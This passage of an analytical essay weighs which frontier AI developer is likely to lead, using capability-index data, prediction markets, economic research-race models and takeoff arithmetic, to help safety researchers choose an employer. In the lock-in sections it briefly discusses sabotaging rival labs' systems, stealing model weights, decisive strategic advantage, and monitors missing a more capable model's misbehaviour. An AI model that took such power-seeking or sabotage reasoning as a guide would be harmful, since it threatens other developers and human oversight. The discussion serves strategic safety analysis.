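In eight of the nine times the lead passed to a different company, the new leader was only 0.3 to 2.8 points ahead of the model it replaced. Epoch AI reported when it launched the index that a gain of five points went with about a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. By that standard, a user would not notice the 0.3 points between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.

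| Change of company | Points ahead of the previous leader |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus over GPT-4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo over Claude 3 Opus | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o | 1.2 |
| o1-mini over Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro over o1 | 2.0 |
| o3 over Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro over GPT-5 Pro | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro over Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 over GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 |

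The exception is September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The best of them on the ECI, o1-mini, was more than a year's progress ahead at the old pace. It is also the only one of the nine cases in which the 90 percent intervals of the two models don't overlap. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval of its own, because its score of 130 is one of the two fixed points of the scale. The lower end for o1-mini is 133.)

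Gemini 3 Pro was probably better than GPT-5 Pro, and o3 was probably better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the intervals overlap in each pair. But several of the short leads could be measurement errors, and Anthropic's first lead could easily be one. Epoch AI notes that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several of the leads.

The most recent change in the September data is among the least certain. Epoch AI's earlier version put GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5 and showed only eight changes of company up to June, with OpenAI in the lead since December 2025. Epoch AI's text for that version gives a total of 17 leading models after GPT-4, although Fable 5 can't be one of them. Either another model briefly led on the older scores or the total includes GPT-4 itself.

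Release dates cause smaller differences. The lead for o1 is 98 days in the earlier version and 104 with the September dates, because their release dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro are six days apart. Epoch AI also dates Claude 3 Opus to February 29, the date in the model's technical name, but Anthropic announced it on March 4. Neither correction would change any company's share by as much as one percentage point.

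All these scores are also retrospective. The index is newer than most of the models in the table, and Epoch AI calculated those models' scores from results that accumulated after release. Someone choosing a job in March 2024 couldn't have looked up whether Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-4. They would have had the companies' own announcements, a few separate benchmarks and the votes on Arena, which didn't always agree.

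The largest correction would be to include models that customers couldn't use. In late April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was almost six points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, the best Anthropic model then on general release. Among generally available models, that looks like a lead of five months for OpenAI, its largest over Anthropic since the first reasoning models. But if Claude Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic was slightly ahead the whole time.

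Dating Anthropic's lead from April instead of June would reduce OpenAI's share of the 1,183 days from 86 percent to between 80 and 83 percent. A similar correction for o3 could eliminate Google's 16 days in the lead in 2025.

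## How well forecasters have predicted the leader

Forecasters have mostly been right about who will lead in a few weeks' time, and a short list of likely leaders has held up for about three years. Forecasters have no good record of picking the right company from that list a year ahead. Forecasts of who will reach a fast takeoff first can't be scored yet.

There is little evidence on how well forecasters have predicted the leader. Few people published dated odds on it before 2025, and most of the odds published since are for first place on Arena, a website that ranks models by blind votes.

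### Musk's email of 2018

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and resigned as its co-chair in February 2018. On December 26, he emailed its leaders that its chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change in execution and resources, according to a transcript posted by the GitHub user sdan (2024). He added that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI (2024) quoted the demand for billions in its account of its dispute with Musk. Musk expected DeepMind to win. In a version of the email in The Tech Emails Files, an archive of court documents, he wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of "Demis", meaning DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

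OpenAI announced GPT-3 seventeen months later and led the world in language models by 2023. But Musk's forecast had a condition, and OpenAI arguably met it. According to OpenAI's timeline, the company announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, less than three months after the email, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. That was a large change in resources, but well short of billions per year. His forecast of zero therefore looks wrong even on a generous reading.

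Musk was right about the cost. In October 2020, after GPT-3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", according to Internal Tech Emails. But Musk was wrong to think that OpenAI couldn't raise the money. He had endorsed the same view in February 2018, when he forwarded a colleague's message arguing that computing power might be all that advanced AI required. The colleague saw no way for OpenAI to reach Google's scale of capital within a decade except by attaching itself to Tesla. Google was then worth about $800 billion, and less than a decade later investors have valued OpenAI at more than that.

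Someone who took Musk's advice about where the future would be decided would have gone to DeepMind.

### What the betting markets expected

The betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket run markets on which model or company will be first on Arena at the end of a month. A contract pays a dollar if the event it covers happens, so a price of 48 cents implies a chance of roughly 48 percent. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, has asked a similar question without money at stake.

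PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026) recorded prices on March 24, 2026 for three dates. The table adds an early crowd forecast from Good Judgment Open and late July prices from Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. All figures are percentages.

| Forecast made | For first place on | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
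| February 2026 | May 29 | 34 | 29.5 | 7.25 | 22 | Presumably Anthropic |
| March 24 | March 31 | 97 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Anthropic |
| March 24 | June 30 | 57 | 26.5 | 28 | 5 | Anthropic |
| March 24 | December 31 | 48 | 26 | 14 | 11 | Not yet known |
| Late July | December 31 | – | 12 | 9 | 3 | Not yet known |

DeFi Rate is the source for the March and June winners. Anthropic also won the month-end checks for April and May, so it was very probably first on May 29.

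The favorite won every time, but this is limited support for the forecasters. Anthropic was already in front in March, so anyone who expected no change would also have been right. The Good Judgment Open figures also seem to reflect only a few people's answers, since all five options had stood at 20 percent a day earlier.

The December market is a harder test because it covers nine months. Google's chances fell from 26 percent in March to 12 percent in late July. Within about three months, Google had released Gemini 4 and won Arena's October check. By November 24, traders on Polymarket gave Google a 97 percent chance of being first at the end of November. That price is weak evidence about December 31, for which DeFi Rate found no prices on either site.

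The July prices deserve less weight than the March ones because so little money was involved that nobody had much reason to correct a bad price. Orrery showed only $1,400 of trading in the contract on Google and $194 in the one on OpenAI, while traders had put $22 million into Polymarket's market for June.

Traders were better at predicting releases than their effects. In March they gave GPT-5.5 a 58 percent chance of coming out by April 30, and OpenAI released it on April 23. OpenAI's chances of leading were much higher for June than for March, which PredictMarketCap attributed to the expected release. But Anthropic kept first place on Arena after GPT-5.5 came out.

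Picking the exact model is harder still. Kalshi's contracts each name one model, and in July, September and October 2026 every contract lost because Kalshi hadn't listed the winning model.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of 57 percent isn't simply right or wrong, so forecasters are usually judged by a score that depends on the probabilities they gave. The Brier score takes the difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the winner and 0 for everyone else. It then squares these differences and adds them up:

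Brier score = Σ (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability given to a company and *o* is the outcome for that company. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong company scores 2.

The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best (lowest) score on average by giving their true beliefs. Suppose two companies have real chances of 60 and 40 percent. A forecaster who gives those figures will average 0.48. One who gives the favorite 100 percent will score 0 when the favorite wins and 2 when it loses, for an average of 0.80.

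Polymarket's March prices for June, for example, add up to 116 percent, because each company has its own contract and nothing forces the prices to total exactly 100 percent. Dividing each price by 1.164 corrects the total, so the prices can be read as probabilities.

| Company | Price | Chance after rescaling | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56.7 | 49% | 1 | 0.263 |
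| OpenAI | 28.0 | 24% | 0 | 0.058 |
| Google | 26.5 | 23% | 0 | 0.052 |
| xAI | 5.2 | 4% | 0 | 0.002 |

The market's total is 0.375, much better than the 0.75 it would have scored by giving each of the four companies a 25 percent chance. Complete confidence in Anthropic would have scored 0, but one lucky result doesn't show that complete confidence is a good policy.

By the same calculation, the March prices will score 0.81 after rescaling if Google is first on December 31, barely better than the 0.83 for giving all six listed companies equal chances. If Anthropic retakes the lead, the March prices will score 0.38.

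### Ranking companies by what they have

Another way to forecast the leader is to compare what each company has for building good models. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five companies on the quality of their models, data, computing power, talent and use of AI to speed up their own research, to predict who would lead at the end of 2026. The newest models at the time of the forecast were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

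| Company | Models | Data | Computing power | Talent | Research automation | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google had the best average, but FutureSearch picked Anthropic because it thought talent and research automation mattered more than the other three factors. It didn't say how much more, and Anthropic overtakes Google only if each of those two factors counts for more than 1.75 times as much as each of the others.

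The two factors that decided the forecast are the hardest to observe. FutureSearch's case that Google was behind in research automation rested partly on anecdotes about how little its engineers used coding agents. The ranks also don't show how far apart the companies are. FutureSearch called the top three effectively tied on model quality, yet the table separates them by as much as it separates the companies further down.

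In late November, FutureSearch's pick looked reasonable on the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI, but not on Arena. FutureSearch had defined the winner as the company with the best AI systems "broadly construed", so people could still disagree at the end of December about whether the pick was right.

### Two simple rules

A forecaster is only useful if they can beat rules that take no skill. One such rule is that the current leader will still lead later, and another is that OpenAI will lead. Both can be tested on Epoch AI's ECI scores since GPT-4.

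There were 14 quarter start dates from April 2023 to July 2026. The company leading on the first day of a quarter also led a quarter later in 8 of 13 cases and a year later in 4 of 10. A forecaster who always predicted that OpenAI would lead a year later would have been right in 6 of those 10 cases.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of dates. Anthropic led for only 40 days in early 2024, but that period included April 1. So did Google's lead in spring 2025, which lasted 16 or 22 days depending on the release date used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With mid-quarter dates instead, from May 15, 2023 to August 15, 2026, the first rule was right in 10 of 13 cases a quarter ahead and 7 of 10 a year ahead. "Always OpenAI" was right in 8 of those 10 year-ahead cases.

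Epoch AI's revisions to the scores also change the results. Claude Fable 5 was one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro when ProPakistani reported on it in June 2026, but slightly behind in the data from early July. With the July scores, the results for the first day of each quarter become 9 of 13, 5 of 10 and, for OpenAI, 7 of 10.

The next table counts every day from March 14, 2023 to about September 3, 2026, instead of one day a quarter, so the results do not depend on which day was sampled.

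| How far ahead | Current leader is in front | OpenAI is in front |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 95% | 80% |
| Four weeks | 82% | 80% |
| 13 weeks | 68% | 79% |
| One year | 59% | 74% |

Predicting that the current leader would still be ahead a week later was much more accurate than always naming OpenAI, but only slightly more accurate for predictions a month ahead. Over longer periods it was less accurate, because it meant picking Anthropic or Google during short leads that OpenAI soon ended.

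The sample has more than a thousand days, but it is effectively small because neighboring days nearly always have the same leader. The data covers only about three and a half separate years, during which the leading company changed nine times. One more long lead for Anthropic would noticeably change the year-ahead results.

The record also doesn't show that OpenAI is a safe choice. Always picking OpenAI looks good partly because the sequence begins with GPT-4, which gave OpenAI its longest lead. On Arena, that rule would have been wrong in all 15 months from August 2025 to October 2026. DeFi Rate's list of Polymarket winners has Google winning the first six months, Anthropic the next eight and Google the last.

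Predicting that the leader would stay the same worked fairly well on Arena over short periods. The winner of one month also won the next in 12 of 14 cases, and the winner three months later was the same in 8 of 12. Only three cases span a full year, and this prediction was right in one of them, October 2026, only because Google had regained the lead after losing it for eight months.

### Why a short list works better

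OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for every leader on the ECI since March 2023 and every monthly winner in DeFi Rate's list, so a shortlist of those three made in spring 2023 would have included every leader since. Many forecasters would have added others. The early Good Judgment Open crowd gave xAI 22 percent, and in mid-2024 many people would have included Meta. Neither company has led, but adding them to the shortlist would have done little harm.

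A list like this can still go out of date. Musk's 2018 list contained Google and, at long odds, Tesla, but not Anthropic, which rose later.

People have also been fairly good at predicting how capable the best models will be. Epoch AI analyzed an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast scores for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the best result was 40.7. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, the median forecast was 1.1 and the best result was 1.13. The forecasters did worse on cybersecurity tasks, where they expected 62 percent and the best model reached 82.

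These questions asked for the best score from any company, which is easier to predict than which company will achieve it. If OpenAI releases a model a few weeks late, Anthropic or Google may still reach the forecast score at about the forecast date. The forecast will then look accurate, even though the delay can decide who leads.

Most times a new company took the lead on the ECI, it led by less than three points, or about ten weeks of progress. A forecaster could predict every company's score a year ahead to within three points and still rank the companies in the wrong order. To get the order right, they would need to know which company would delay its next flagship model from June to September.

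### Who will reach a takeoff first

The forecasts that matter most to a safety researcher are about who will first develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), a question on the forecast-combining site Metaculus, had answers from 61 people in August 2025 and 78 by mid-2026, the latest figure available.

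| Company | August 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | 34.6% | 33.1% |
| Anthropic | 18.2% | 26.4% |
| OpenAI | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Everyone else | 26.0% | 18.9% |

Alphabet's share barely changed, although by mid-2026 Google had fallen behind on both the ECI and Arena. The forecasters may have given more weight to Google's money and chips than to its current models. The technology news site The Information reported that traders in two markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money, also made Google DeepMind the favorite to develop AGI first.

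Anthropic's eight-point rise is harder to interpret because it came in a year when its models took first place on Arena and the ECI. Those results may have been evidence about who will lead in the long run, since better models can help a company do research. But if forecasters were mostly reacting to the latest rankings, their odds will have the same weakness as expecting today's leader to stay ahead.

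The first company to build a system that meets a definition of AGI may not be leading when a fast takeoff begins, because another company could be further along in automating its research. FutureSearch made research automation central to its pick for this reason, but public measurements of it are rare. According to Globaia's summary, the evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR assessed only Anthropic, so its estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI or Google.

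The Metaculus question stays open until the end of 2075 unless a result settles it sooner, and it can produce only one result to score. If Alphabet came first, a forecast of 33 percent would get a better Brier score than one of 20 percent, but that wouldn't show that 33 percent had been the right odds.

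## Whether a lead would last through a fast takeoff

First place on the ECI has changed hands often since 2023, but the speed of progress in those years depended on human researchers. In a fast takeoff, AI would do most of the research. A small lead might then grow too large for rivals to close, or rivals might keep catching up as they do now. We can't tell which from past turnover, because all of it happened before AI could run a research program by itself.

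### Research races in economics

Economists have asked since the early 1980s whether a company that is ahead in research tends to stay ahead. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery gave a reason it might. In their model, a monopolist and a newcomer compete for the patent on a new technology, and whichever spends more on research wins. Suppose the monopolist earns $100 million a year and would keep earning that if it won the patent. If the newcomer wins, competition lowers prices, so the newcomer earns $50 million and the old monopolist $30 million. The patent is therefore worth $50 million a year to the newcomer and $70 million to the monopolist, so the monopolist will outspend the newcomer.

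Gilbert explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) that this works only if the biggest spender is almost certain to win, the patent closes off every other route to the technology, and the monopolist starts with no competitors. Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) objected that companies can also sell patent rights, in which case newcomers who are better at research always win.

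AI developers hardly fit this picture. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already compete closely, and no patent stops one of them from building a model like another's. The monopolist's extra motive also disappears if the new technology makes the old one worthless, because a newcomer could then earn as much from the patent as the monopolist could. Far superhuman AI might well make today's models worthless.

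Jennifer Reinganum studied this case in 1983 and reached the opposite conclusion. In her model, spending more on research makes a discovery more likely but never certain. The chance that a company succeeds by time *t* is

1 − e^(−*ht*)

where *h* is its success rate, which rises with spending. A discovery would replace the profits that the incumbent already makes, so the incumbent has less to gain than a challenger and spends less. If the incumbent's success rate is 2 percent a month and the challenger's is 3 percent, the challenger gets there first 60 percent of the time. Against two such challengers, the incumbent wins only 25 percent of the time.

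Reinganum assumed that past research gives no head start, so a company with five years of work behind it is as likely to succeed next month as one that began yesterday and spends as much. AI that does AI research breaks this assumption, because each better model helps build the next. The incumbent's reluctance to replace its own products is probably weak here too, since the profits from today's models are small compared with what a developer would expect from superhuman AI.

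In other economists' models, experience helps a company win. If research involves no luck, a company that is far enough ahead can guarantee a win, and its rivals may as well give up. When luck plays a part, a follower can overtake the leader, though in most of these models the leader remains the favorite. Gilbert describes an exception in simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski, where the leader eases off and relies on what it already knows while the follower spends more to catch up. This always happens when experience has diminishing returns.

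*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) analyzes when the gap between two competing companies grows or shrinks. In the model, who gains ground depends on chance and on each company's effort. The gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the companies' combined profits, after subtracting the cost of their efforts. Two AI developers with equally good models may force each other's prices down, while one that is far ahead can charge more, which would favor a growing gap. But the cost of effort can reverse this result, and in some cases the laggard works harder even though every other influence favors the leader.

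These theories mostly explain who tries harder. In a takeoff lasting ten weeks, every developer near the front would presumably do as much research as its chips allowed, so the outcome would depend more on how much progress that research produced and how easily rivals could copy it. Gilbert's survey leaves out knowledge that leaks to imitators and lowers their costs, and such leaks could matter a lot in AI.

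### A two-month lead

In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional company automates its own research while its rivals are three to nine months behind. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged the real race to be closer, with a lead of zero to two months among the top American companies.

Suppose the leader is two months ahead, and its research speeds up tenfold once its AI reaches some threshold, such as being able to plan and run most experiments unaided. The follower reaches the same threshold two months later. By then the leader has made as much progress as it would have in 20 months at the old rate. The follower now speeds up tenfold as well, so the gap stays at 20 months of progress. The follower is still two months behind in calendar time, because it will take two months to get to where the leader is now.

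While the speed-up is constant and the same for both,

gap in progress = lead on the calendar × speed-up

Other assumptions give very different results. The table measures each gap in months of progress at the old rate.

| Assumption | Gap when the follower reaches the threshold | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both work 10 times as fast | 20 | Stays at 20 |
| Speed starts at 10 times and doubles every month | 30 | 60 after one more month, 120 after two |
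| Waiting for experiments limits the speed-up to 2.5 times | 5 | Stays at 5 |
| The speed-up ends after 30 months' worth of progress | 20 | Back to 2 after three more months |
| The follower has 50 percent more chips and works 15 times as fast | 20 | Closes after four more months |

When the speed doubles every month, the leader makes 10 months of progress in its first month past the threshold, 20 in its second and 40 in its third. The follower goes through the same sequence two months late. Having 50 percent more chips wouldn't let it catch up in this case. If chips raised its speed in proportion without shortening the doubling time, it would need more than four times as many as the leader to get ahead.

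The limit of 2.5 (1/0.4) comes from assuming that waiting for experiments used to take 40 percent of research time, and that AI can't shorten the wait without more chips.

In the case where the speed-up ends, the leader runs out of improvements it can make with its existing chips after three months and returns to the old rate. The follower keeps going at ten times the old rate until it reaches the same point. The leader's advantage is large for only a few months, so it lasts only if the leader uses that time to stop its rivals or get many more chips.

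### How far research has sped up

Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest that AI made them 1.25 times as fast at coding at first and 4 times as fast seven months later, in April 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, compares this with a METR study that found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figure was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. One of the update's three forecasters estimates that the current speed-up is 2 times. He thinks that at a speed-up of about 20 times, the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI.

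He also expects the part of the speed-up above 1 to double every five months. Going from 2 to 20 times means growing that part from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The update's estimate from the surveys, after correcting for one unusually strong model, is a doubling time of three and a half months. At that rate, starting from the staff's figure of 4 times, the speed-up would reach 20 times about nine months after April 2026. The staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them, but the estimates differ enough that the threshold could be very close or more than a year away.

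Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because experiments still need time and chips. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, which is closer to the research speedup the example needs. At twice the old rate, a two-month lead equals what used to be four months of progress.

Training also takes time, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate at about three months for a new top model. Unless developers shorten this, a leader two months ahead wouldn't have finished its first full retraining when the follower reached the threshold. Fine-tuning an existing model is much quicker, and Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, describe possible ways around both long training runs and compute-heavy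 experiments. The AI Futures Project has since added retraining to its forecasting model, which made its predicted takeoffs somewhat slower.

Whether the speed-up would compound depends on how fast good ideas get harder to find. If doubling research effort more than doubles software quality, each advance comes sooner than the last. Davidson and colleagues report an estimate of 1.2 doublings of software quality for each doubling of effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so they give about even odds that better software alone could keep progress accelerating.

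A later paper by Davidson, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives about a 60 percent chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten. A tenfold speed-up lasting a whole year would produce ten years of progress, so the example is near the fast end of what he expects. A burst of two or three months would be easier to achieve and could be enough to open the 20-month gap.

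### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power, measured in H100s, each developer had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | Estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
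| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had almost 50 percent more than Anthropic, which is about the advantage that let the follower catch up in four months in the example. But the figure for Anthropic is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about three quarters as much data center capacity as OpenAI. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing that year was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference.

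The difference in chips used for research was probably smaller. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025, while Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training. Spending has been rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If capacity grew at the same rates, Anthropic would go from 68 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 to about 91 percent a year later.

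These totals could change quickly in a takeoff. OpenAI could nearly double its research capacity by cutting off its customers, but it would lose most of its revenue. Google could give DeepMind chips that it now uses for advertising or rents to other companies. Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*, and their AI labs use only part of it.

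Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they run on. Anthropic rents from Google and SpaceX, among others, and both have AI labs that compete with it. If Anthropic reached the threshold first, these two rivals would control some of the chips it needed to extend its lead. Contracts would protect it to some degree, but either company might choose to break its contract if it thought the race was about to end.

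### The case for lock-in

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. He argued that if a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish its takeoff before a second project begins one. If a takeoff lasts many years, several projects will probably be taking off at the same time. He thought either outcome was possible for takeoffs of intermediate length.

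The length of a lead matters less than how it compares with the length of the takeoff. If a developer has a two-month lead and takeoff lasts ten weeks, the follower would begin when the leader had almost finished. In early 2026, two of the AI Futures Project's forecasters had median estimates of about one and two years for the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence. If takeoff lasts a year, a follower two months behind would begin when the leader still had ten months to go.

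If a follower finishes two months after the leader with an equally strong system, the leader has to use those two months to lock in its lead, for example by buying up chips, sabotaging its rivals' systems or persuading a government to shut them down. Davidson and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power strongly among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. Chip manufacturers and their suppliers would have much less influence than in a slower takeoff that depended on better hardware.

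Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar argument about countries. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, he has suggested that AI that helps build smarter AI could give the United States a durable advantage over China. *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes* questions whether self-improvement would secure the current leaders' position.

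A leader that slows down for safety could lose its lead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a pause between human-level and superhuman AI would be especially valuable for safety, and that a bigger lead makes pausing easier. In the two-month example, a leader that paused for one month would be only 10 months of progress ahead when the follower reached the threshold. If it paused for two, the follower would catch up. Lock-in is therefore more likely when the leader doesn't slow down, which is also when its safety researchers have had the least success.

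### The case for catching up

The example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If the follower could always obtain the leader's methods or models within a month, the calendar gap would shrink from two months to one, and the gap in progress from 20 months to 10.

Theft would be the quickest way for a follower to catch up. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in files that a thief can copy. A follower with enough chips could use the stolen model to run the same AI researchers as the leader within a week. The timelines update judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure against current AI agents. A takeoff would give attackers better hacking tools and a stronger motive, though the leader could use its own AI for defense.

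Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one. The leader can prevent this by keeping its model internal. Rivals would still know that a certain result was possible, which can save them months of trying things that don't work.

Staff who change companies take what they know with them. Bergal thought in *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020) that large AI organizations couldn't keep their software secret from determined rivals, partly because secrecy made it harder to recruit. At the time, smaller teams were reproducing impressive results with far fewer resources, but leading developers now publish much less. People also change jobs too slowly to spread much knowledge during a ten-week takeoff, and once AI makes most of the discoveries, a departing engineer may not understand them well enough to repeat them elsewhere.

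Chinese labs are the best current evidence that a follower can stay close with few chips. The timelines update estimates, with little confidence, that China has around 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and it puts China's best models about four months behind on the ECI. The forecasters suspect the gap is larger, because they saw no Chinese model that matched Claude Mythos Preview. Four months is also a long time if research speeds up tenfold. Chinese labs have kept up while American companies were selling access to their best models, and they might not keep up if those sales stopped.

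Governments could also close the gap by merging several companies' projects. Forethought notes that pooling chips would speed up research but bureaucracy might slow it down. A merger would put at least some of the followers' safety researchers into the leading project.

Permanent lock-in seems less likely than a large but temporary lead, because lock-in requires a takeoff about as short as the lead, good security, and a leader that is willing and able to hold its rivals back. With two companies level on the ECI and a third close behind, the lead at the threshold could be only a few weeks, though that could be enough if research kept accelerating.

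### What this means for choosing an employer

If the lead locks in, the lasting leader will be whoever is in front when the threshold is crossed, and nobody can date that moment in advance. If the leader's research had begun to accelerate during the 16 days Google led in spring 2025, Google might have kept the lead, and a safety researcher at OpenAI would then have been at the wrong company for good. Frequent changes of leader before the threshold make such a wrong guess more likely.

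Without lock-in, several developers would have very powerful systems within months of one another, much as in a slow takeoff. A researcher at the second- or third-place company would still have important work to do, so a wrong guess about which developer will lead would matter less.

Suppose a researcher gives lock-in a 30 percent chance and thinks her employer has a 40 percent chance of leading at the threshold. If the two are independent, the chance that she ends up permanently at the wrong company is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent. But they may not be independent. If the most likely leader also has the most chips, it could keep its lead more easily than a surprise winner could, so lock-in would be more likely when the favorite wins. The chance would then be below 18 percent for someone who joined the favorite.

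## What it costs to be at the wrong developer

A safety researcher whose company falls behind doesn't lose everything she has worked on. The leader's staff may read her papers, run her software or bring in an evaluator who uses her tests. Her misplacement cost is the value her work would have had at the leader, minus the value of the same work done elsewhere that still reaches the leader. If the work would be worth *V* at the leader, and a share *e* of that value gets there from outside, then

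misplacement cost = *V* × (1 − *e*)

Exportable research is safety work that one developer produces and others can adopt, such as a published test or training method. Its *e* can be high. *e* is close to zero for advice given in a meeting about whether to pause a training run.

### What she would lose

The monitoring specialist with three job offers might pick a company that doesn't end up leading. She would then have no say when the leading company's managers decided how closely to watch their research agents, and she might not hear about the decision until it was too late to object.

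She also couldn't use the leader's internal models. She could test her methods on her own employer's best model, which is more than most academics can do. But in a fast takeoff, that model could be more than a year of progress behind the leader's. A monitor that catches all of her employer's model's misbehavior might miss misbehavior by the leader's more capable model.

Some of a safety researcher's methods might fit only her own company's systems. Interpretability researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into pieces that people can label, and they have to train a new one for each model. A monitoring system also depends on how a company stores its logs and what its agents are allowed to do. The leading developer may easily adopt the idea behind such a system, but someone there still has to rebuild the system itself.

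Her ties to her employer could make all this worse. Frontier developers pay staff partly in shares, so a researcher who advised her company to stop competing and help the leader would be arguing against her own financial interest. If most of her friends work there too, she may be slow to accept that it has fallen behind. These ties could affect which papers she writes, though they wouldn't make a finished paper less useful to the leader.

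The total depends on the job. Suppose 40 percent of her value at the leading developer would come from influencing decisions, 40 percent from building a monitoring system and 20 percent from gathering evidence that a model was dangerous. If she could supply none of the influence, half of the monitoring and three quarters of the evidence from outside, *e* would be 35 percent.

### A worked example

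Suppose a researcher's work would be worth 100 units at the leading developer, and her employer has a 40 percent chance of leading when it matters.

| Share exported (*e*) | Units that reach the leader from outside | Misplacement cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 54 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 6 |

A researcher's expected loss is the share of her work's value that she would lose at the wrong company, multiplied by the 60 percent chance that she is at one. If her work would keep 90 percent of its value there, her expected loss is only 6 percent, and she might as well choose the job she likes best. The expected loss rises to 54 percent if her work would keep only 10 percent of its value.

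The same assumptions show whether she should try to forecast better or make her work easier to export. If *p* is the chance that her employer leads, she can expect to deliver

100 × [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *e*]

units. Raising *p* from 40 to 50 percent adds 9 units if *e* is 10 percent, 5 if it is 50 percent and 1 if it is 90 percent. Raising *e* by ten percentage points adds 6 units in every case. Exportability is therefore the better investment whenever *e* is already larger than *p*. It may also be the easier one to improve, given how poorly people have predicted the leader a year ahead.

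The definition compares the same work in two places, so it overstates the loss for a researcher who can switch projects. Suppose one project is worth 100 units at the leader and delivers 20 percent of that value when done elsewhere, while another is worth 70 units and delivers 80 percent. At the leader, she would choose the first project and deliver 100 units. At any other company she would choose the second and deliver 56, so she loses 44 units by being there, instead of the 80 she would lose if she stayed with the first project.

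The formula also counts only safety work that reaches the leading developer. If that developer's lead doesn't become permanent and several companies soon have dangerous systems, the researcher's work on her own employer's safeguards has value that the formula leaves out.

### Careless leaders and careless equals

In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued for exportable research. He imagines ten worried employees at a careless company, who would have many more allies at other developers and independent organizations. Those allies could make the ten much more effective.

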